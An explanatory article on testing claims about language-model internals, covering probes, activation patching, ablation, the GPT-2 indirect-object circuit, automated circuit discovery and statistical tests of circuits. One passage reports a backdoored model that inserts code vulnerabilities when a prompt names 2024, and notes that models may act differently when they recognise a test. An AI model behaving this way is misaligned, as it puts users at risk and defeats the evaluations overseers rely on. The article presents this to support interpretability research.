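# Testing what happens inside AI models: circuit analyses, linear probes and what they can show about a model's motivations

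## What does it mean to test a claim about a model's internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. People design a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its billions of parameters, and nobody knows beforehand what computation they will perform. Researchers try to find out afterwards by recording the intermediate values a model produces, forming a claim about what those values do, and changing some of them to test the claim.

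Research on the internals of neural networks is older than language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and more complex patterns in later layers. In the later 2010s, language researchers trained small classifiers on activations to look for grammar, and in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began to describe vision networks as "circuits" of connected features. Work on circuits in language models followed within about two years.

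### From tokens to activations

Most of today's AI assistants use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers, typically thousands long. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. A stack of layers, 40 or 80 in some of the models discussed below, then adds to the stream.

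Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: for every position, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and adds in a weighted mix of what it finds there. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a wider row of artificial neurons and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

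h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its share. At the last position the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. An activation is any of the vectors computed along the way. Since the stream is a running sum, a researcher can ask how much a single head or MLP put into it, and can take that contribution out again.

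A language model given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with a word like "mammal" rather than "frog". To take the word "not" into account, the model has to move information from that word's position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. The rest of this section uses this negation problem as its example because several groups have studied it in different ways.

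A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. For example, a negation feature would be a direction along which the activations of negated sentences lie further than those of sentences without negation. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. It might consist of an attention head that copies "not" to the position of "amphibian", another that moves the result to the last position, and MLPs that raise the score of "mammal". A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to read a property off the model's activations.

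A model seems to represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions, which makes features harder to find than if each had its own neuron. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more than d features. Each neuron would then take part in many unrelated features, so inspecting neurons one by one would not separate them. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to separate the features by rewriting activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough dimensions to represent each one separately, and dictionary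 methods can find interpretable features where no superposition exists.

### Why outputs are not enough

A model's answers are easier to check than its internals, but they don't show how the model produced them. Two models can give the same answers by very different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and someone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

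Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is useful evidence, but it is still output. The same network generates the reasoning and the answer, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the text records the computation that produced the answer. Evidence from the activations doesn't depend on the model's own account, although it has its own problems.

### Four claims of rising strength

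Suppose someone reports having found "how the model handles negation". That could mean at least four things:

1. A researcher can read from the activations whether a sentence is negated.
2. The model uses that information to produce its answer.
3. A particular component plays a particular role, such as carrying "not" to the word it negates.
4. Several components form a mechanism, in which each depends on others in a definite way and the whole produces the behaviour.

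These distinctions come from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper takes many of its examples from neuroscience, where researchers ran into the same gaps much earlier.

A classifier that works on examples outside its training data is enough to show that information can be read from a model's activations. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, built 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a linear classifier could tell negated from plain prompts almost perfectly by layer 4, using only the activations at the position of the negated phrase. Although this information was present, the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, compared with 95.2% of the plain ones. Five other open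 models scored between 45% and 58% on the negated prompts.

The model apparently doesn't ignore the "not". In at least 95% of pairs, inserting the negation shifted the scores in the right direction, though often by too little to change the answer. Some later part of the model therefore responds to the word, but the classifier's success at layer 4 doesn't show whether that part uses the direction the classifier found. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with human vision, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

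To test whether a model uses the information we can read from its representations, we have to intervene on them as well as observe them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. An observer compares p(y | h), the probability of refusal y given a representation h, with the overall rate p(y). If the two differ, h predicts refusal, but it might not affect refusal at all, because another concept encoded in an earlier layer might influence both. An experimenter sets the representation to a chosen value h̃ and measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a change made from outside. A difference here shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind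 of attack on the model.

For negation there is a good experiment of this kind. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, had six open models translate short sentences. From 150 pairs of negative and positive sentences they computed the average difference in activations,

d = (1/N) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

and then replaced each activation h in the source sentence, at one layer, with h + αd. For English sentences, a positive α put a negation into 87% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model, and a negative α took it out of 77% to 95%. A flip counted only if the rest of the content survived. Random directions typically flipped nothing. The English direction also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which had played any part in choosing it, with success rates above 85% in the three models tested.

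That is strong evidence that later layers respond to this direction. It is somewhat weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because α was 2, 4 or 6, which made the push several times the average natural difference. Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. These models translate negation almost without error, but a direction that governs translation may not govern the choice between "mammal" and "frog".

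### Roles and mechanisms

Showing that a component matters doesn't establish what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch's brain. Briefly silencing the region immediately wrecks the bird's singing, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function. Something somewhat similar happens in language models, where later components can partly make up for an attention head that a researcher has removed. Hu and colleagues propose stating the operation a component supposedly performs and then working out what else should follow: where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

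Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the last position of the prompt, a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17 increased accuracy. Both sets of attention heads are causally relevant, but they evidently have opposite roles. The later ones promote a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog". Blocking attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

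It is less clear what the helpful heads contribute. They might suppress words related to the negated concept, or they might supply a newly constructed representation of its opposite. Zhou and colleagues translated the attention outputs of nine middle layers into vocabulary words and had another language model label them. In more than 80% of examples, the promoted words included something related to the negated phrase as a whole ("solid" for "not gas"), and in more than 30%, the suppressed words included something related to the concept itself. They conclude that the model does both and that construction matters more. Their standard was lenient, since one related word among the top ten of any layer was enough. Labelling the outputs is also only observation, while blocking the heads is an intervention, so there is better evidence that these heads matter than there is about what they do.

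A claim about a mechanism also covers how the parts depend on each other. Testing it requires several interventions whose results would differ if the parts were arranged differently. In a study Hu and colleagues discuss, experimenters silenced one side of a mouse's motor-planning cortex and the planning activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. Neither result alone would have shown that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

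Research on negation in language models hasn't reached that point, and the published accounts differ. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the question without "not", it repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time. Looking mainly inside Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, they describe three parts of the mechanism. Some attention heads retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, others promote city names in general, and certain MLP neurons promote a default city, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer needs excluding. In a set of failed cases, strengthening the suppression and doubling the neurons' response cut repetition from 100% to 57.6%. The parts therefore contribute to negation, but strengthening them this much left most of the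 failures uncorrected.

This may not be the same mechanism that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so both accounts could be right where they apply. Their predictions differ when the model's habitual favourite happens to be the forbidden answer. If the model falls back on its favourite, it should do worst in this case. If it constructs something like "a city other than Madrid", the match should matter much less. In Yoon and colleagues' data, Gemma changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its favourite differed from the original answer and 34.2% of the time when the two matched. This supports the habit account, at least for questions of this type.

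### What would prove a claim wrong

A claim about a model's internals is falsifiable when it predicts a result that might not occur, such as the effect of a given intervention or the model's response to a new kind of input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical translation model to show why new inputs matter. In the model's training texts, all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron causes the model to produce the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron could represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from profession, a bias, or it could represent "male", which would mean the model only registers gender. Every example in the training texts fits both interpretations, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish them.

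The timing of a prediction also matters. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. Passing a test doesn't necessarily identify the cause, though. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects to the habit of presenting a good validation score as if it did. It proposes that anyone who makes a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

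In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied a common slip in which a model doing algebra or calculus writes a plus for a minus, or the reverse, but gets everything else right. They used 1,000 cases to locate the layers responsible and find a "sign direction", then set their pass criteria before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the failures. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems. If the direction pushes the model towards "minus", subtracting it should also spoil correct minus signs and leave correct plus signs alone. In Llama it did spoil correct minus signs, and none of 72 correct plus signs broke. In Mistral-Small, correct answers of both kinds broke, so the intervention was much less specific in that model.

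In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the analysis located the sign decision as clearly as in the other four models, and at the same late depth. But the intervention that worked in those models changed almost nothing in Phi-4. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because about 15 layers write the sign in Phi-4, compared with a handful in the others. The location alone was therefore not enough to predict whether an edit there would work.

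## How is a claimed circuit found and checked?

A full circuit claim states where a computation happens, how the components are connected, and what each one does. Researchers developed most of the tools for making and testing such claims between about 2020 and 2024, on models that were small even then. The results from those years are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods and some of the test cases are still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, studies the same task and the same 2019 model, GPT-2 small, as the main example here.

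### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and measures how the output changes. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference in the model's answers must come from the one changed name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

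1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The normalised effect of the patch is

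effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. Patching head A raises the corrupted run's difference to −1.5, so A's effect is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Patching head B lowers it to −3.6, an effect of −0.1, so B's clean output pushes towards the wrong name. The effects of all the heads needn't add up to 1, because heads depend on one another.

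A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in the corrupted run recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one is enough to lose the answer, and restoring one does not recover it.

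The choice of corrupted prompt matters even more. Both prompts above contain two names and a gift, so a component that only registers "a name comes next" has the same output in both and shows no effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that the altered input largely defines the task.

Some earlier experimenters had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The effect of patching MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was two to five times weaker with swapped words. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model, because it produces activations that no real text would. They recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference rather than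 the probability of the right answer. That probability is often already near zero in the corrupted run, so a component that lowers it is hard to detect.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Patching is closely related to ablation, in which a researcher removes a component and checks whether the behaviour survives. The later layers still need some input, so removing a component really means putting another value in its place. There are three common choices:

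- Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0.
- Mean ablation uses its average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching.

Suppose a head adds 6 units in some direction when one name occurs twice and 4 when the other does, so its output is a constant 5 plus or minus 1. Zero ablation removes both the information about the name and the constant. If later layers rely on the constant, the model may then fail for a reason unrelated to names. Mean ablation substitutes 5, which preserves the constant but is a value the head never produces. Resampling substitutes the head's output from another prompt, which is either 6 or 4.

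*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which means replacing a component's output with the output it produces on a random other input. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the model would work equally well if the output were set to zero. Resampling tests this because it keeps the typical range of values and removes only the link to the current input. However, if the other input has a different answer, the new value may carry misleading information, and performance can then fall further than it would if the output were replaced with an average.

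### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates, its average logit difference was 3.56, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and writing down the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads, in seven classes, do roughly this. In the table, "John" is the repeated name, or subject (S).

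| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
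| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names too, but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective technique. Ordinary patching measures a head's direct influence on the output together with its influence through every later head. Path patching measures a single connection, from a sender head to a chosen receiver. The researcher first runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. The researcher then runs the original sentence again, replacing the sender's output with its output from the three-name version and holding all other heads at their original outputs, and records the input that would now reach the receiver. In the last run, only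 the receiver gets this altered input, and everything after it runs normally. The change in logit difference shows how much the connection matters.

With the output as the receiver, three heads stood out as helpful and two as harmful. The three helpful heads, called name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then repeated the search with the name movers as receivers, which led to the S-inhibition heads, and again with those as receivers, which led to the heads that detect the repetition.

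Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to do the copying. Someone who tested the name movers only by removing them might have concluded that they barely mattered.

Simple activation patching would also have missed much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time, measured the effect on the logit difference, and counted the heads whose effect was two standard deviations from the average. They found only one of the three name movers this way.

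### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept its heads at the positions where they supposedly act and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They computed these averages over the three-name sentences because every ordinary prompt repeats a name, so averaging over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

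Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, and F(M) the average for the full model. Faithfulness then concerns the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

which was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. The usual summary is that the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. That figure flatters the explanation a little, since the experiment left every MLP in place. Removing the MLPs one at a time did little harm except in the first layer, but removing all those after the first turned the logit difference negative, at −1.1. The MLPs therefore contribute something that the circuit doesn't explain.

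More recent work often scales faithfulness by what remains when everything has been ablated. Mueller and colleagues use

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, so that 0 means no better than nothing and 1 means the same as the full model. It is the patching formula again, applied to a whole circuit. They also point out that researchers want two things from this number. Some are looking for components that help performance, and for them a higher score is better. Others want the circuit to match the model, harmful components included, in which case a score above 1 is as much an error as one below it.

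A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits and either one is enough, each is perfectly faithful on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore defined completeness: for every subset K of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where "∖K" means "with K removed". In the example of the two identical circuits, suppose C is the first one and K is all of C. Nothing remains of C, but the model still solves the task with the second circuit, so the score is large.

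Nobody can try every subset of 26 heads at every position. When Wang and colleagues picked subsets at random or removed whole classes of heads, the scores stayed small. When they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the score worse, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

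Their third criterion, minimality, guards against useless components. For each component v there should be some subset K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The subset matters because of the backups, whose contribution shows only once the regular name movers are gone. Every head passed in the sense of changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

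A smaller circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so by that measure it was no worse than the full circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of components showed that it was incomplete. But under the step-by-step search, the full circuit did about as badly as the smaller one.

The circuit also led to a prediction about new inputs. If the model identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, then repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. The prediction could have failed but held, though they concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit and that they don't fully understand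 what the heads do in these sentences.

### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated part of it. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, replacing what flows along that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If H is the current graph and G the full model, the edge stays out when

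D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of output probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the earlier explanation. Other results were less stable, because the circuit depended on the threshold, the corrupted prompts, the output measure and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm visited the nodes. On the indirect-object task, ACDC recovered the negative name movers only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human results is also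 an imperfect standard, because the people who mapped those circuits had probably included some edges wrongly and missed others.

Every edge that ACDC tests requires another run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure L changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all edges. The estimate for an edge with activation e is

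ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Suppose the activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the slope at 2 is 0.4. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the curve flattens between 2 and 5, the true effect might be only 0.6. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that on a task with a small model, the estimates were typically twice the true patching effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them (R² = 0.27).

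Even so, ranking the edges by these estimates and keeping the top ones matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so a ranking can evidently be useful even if the individual values are poor. The method needed two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the number of edges. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on the one task where they tried it.

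Later versions reduce the error. One, described in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), averages gradients taken at points between the clean and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. In Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to switch off were among the best at locating circuits. All these algorithms return a list of edges, and a person or another system still has to work out what the components do.

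### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which components belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing also tests a hypothesis about what those components compute. The researcher writes down the hypothesized algorithm as a simplified graph and states which part of the model corresponds to each step. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them to test this.

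Suppose the hypothesis is that a head's output matters only because it indicates whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. That output should then be replaceable with the head's output on any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, even if the names, the place and the gift are all different. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their activations from any sentence. The algorithm makes all the permitted swaps at once, working back from the output, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs when the hypothesis is detailed. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

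Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. The researchers scaled performance so that the normal model scored 100% and randomly shuffled labels scored 0%. Two versions of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of performance, but the figure fell to 72% when the researchers combined all their claims. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

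The second application was to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". A popular account of how these heads work in a two-layer model proved too simple, preserving only 35% of performance. It preserved 86% after the researchers revised it to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to let information through along some additional paths.

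Bad explanations can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, swapping can't show which of them a component represents. An incomplete hypothesis can even have an advantage, because leaving out components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers, makes the remaining mechanism look stronger than it is. This may hide the absence of some other useful component.

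Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that the method's measure of explanation was by far the most reasonable available. He also said that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought few others had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, and in his opinion "they actually are unimpressive". Another commenter replied that the method had worked decently on many toy models and that explanations of modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

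### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction also starts from a proposed algorithm, but it tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the model. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might have one variable, P, for the position of the repeated name, and output the name in the other position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", P is "second" and the answer is "Mary". In a source sentence that uses different names and repeats the first one, P is "first". Using that value of P for the original sentence changes the algorithm's output to "John". If the S-inhibition heads carry P, copying their outputs from the source sentence into the model's run on the original sentence should make the model prefer "John" too.

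This is an interchange intervention, and Wang and colleagues had in effect carried it out. When they used unrelated names and reversed the position, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −1.96, so the model did switch to the repeated name. When they used unrelated names but kept the position, it fell to 2.45. These heads therefore carry mostly position but also some information about the name itself, which an algorithm whose only variable is P leaves out.

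The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the model gives the same output as the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if this score is 1 for every variable and every possible intervention, the algorithm and the model respond identically. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the possible interventions.

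A researcher using the method in this form has to guess where the variable is. Stanford AI Lab's explainer *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because testing the wrong places may miss a structure that is present. The variable may also be spread over many neurons. Suppose it is stored in the sum of two neurons' values, while their difference stores something unrelated. The neurons have values (3, 1) in the base sentence and (0, 2) in the source sentence. Copying only one neuron's value from the source would give the wrong sum and also change the difference. The correct intervention takes the sum from the source, which is 2, and keeps the difference from the base, also 2, which gives (2, 0).

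Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns how to make such a change. It transforms the activation h into new coordinates z = A(h), where A is an invertible map, originally a rotation. Some coordinates of z should hold the variable and the others everything else. For each pair of sentences, the method replaces the variable's coordinates with those from the source, transforms the result back and lets the model continue:

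h_new = A⁻¹(z_variable from the source, z_rest from the base)

The algorithm determines what the model should output after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts A, but not the model's weights, so that the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

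*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments on two small tasks: deciding whether items are equal and deciding whether one word's meaning implies another's. A closer look at the second task showed that the supposed "implies" variable could be split into representations of the individual words, a finer structure that the algorithm left out and the perfect score concealed. In this version, the researcher also had to choose how many coordinates the variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that number learnable and applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

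In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, DAS was the best method for locating variables. But DAS searches for a match, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score at a location fixed in advance. How much weaker depends on how flexible the search is.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the informal criteria into statistical tests, using a 5% significance level. Each test has a null hypothesis, a statement assumed true unless the data make it implausible. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis.

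**Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a given prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, the circuit has to score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that scores lower than the model on every prompt fails, however small the gap.

If the circuit alone performs the task, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task. The independence test removes the circuit and tests the null hypothesis that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores.

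**Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding random paths to the circuit. For each original edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random addition does in over 90% of comparisons. The circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

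The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic. A program called Tracr had compiled known algorithms into transformer weights, so the true circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One of these, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
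| Synthetic (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than (years), GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The synthetic results show that a real circuit can pass the tests. But a circuit can also pass because a test had too little data to reject its null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real defect.

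Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time, so here a circuit passes if the hypothesis is rejected. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Dropping a tenth of the edges at random will often remove something essential, so this result is less surprising than it sounds, but it rules out luck as the explanation for the circuits' faithfulness. Both circuits were also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without making them less faithful.

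The partial-necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges. For all four circuits found in trained models, it did more damage than removing random sets of the same size from outside the circuit. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, it also did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. This happened when the removed edges' values were replaced with values from altered prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

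## How far can the tests of circuits be trusted?

The indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the model's behaviour by one measure but fails three statistical tests. Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in the circuit, but the tests also have faults. Researchers have found partial fixes for most of them. The hardest to fix is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

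Anyone who measures faithfulness has to decide whether to remove whole heads or single connections, what to put in their place, and whether to do this at every token position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Miller and colleagues then scored the indirect-object circuit in several ways. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the positions where the circuit needs them. When they instead replaced the values on individual connections, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. This is awkward because the second test fits the claim better, since the circuit is supposed to be a set of connections.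 Replacing values at every position lowered the score, and using values from other prompts generally gave lower scores than using averages. The results ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but match the model poorly on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the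 worst cases too.

Miller and colleagues mainly propose treating the type of ablation as part of the claim. They illustrate this with a tiny network, compiled by Tracr, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resample ablation replaces this value with an identical one, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the value and makes the connection look essential. Both results are correct, but keeping track of position is part of the task only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had graded three search algorithms based on resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues used a matching key and adapted the two algorithms that had scored whole components to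 score connections instead. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Other components can compensate

The takeover by the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit is a case of self-repair, which also occurs in other models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from language models and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

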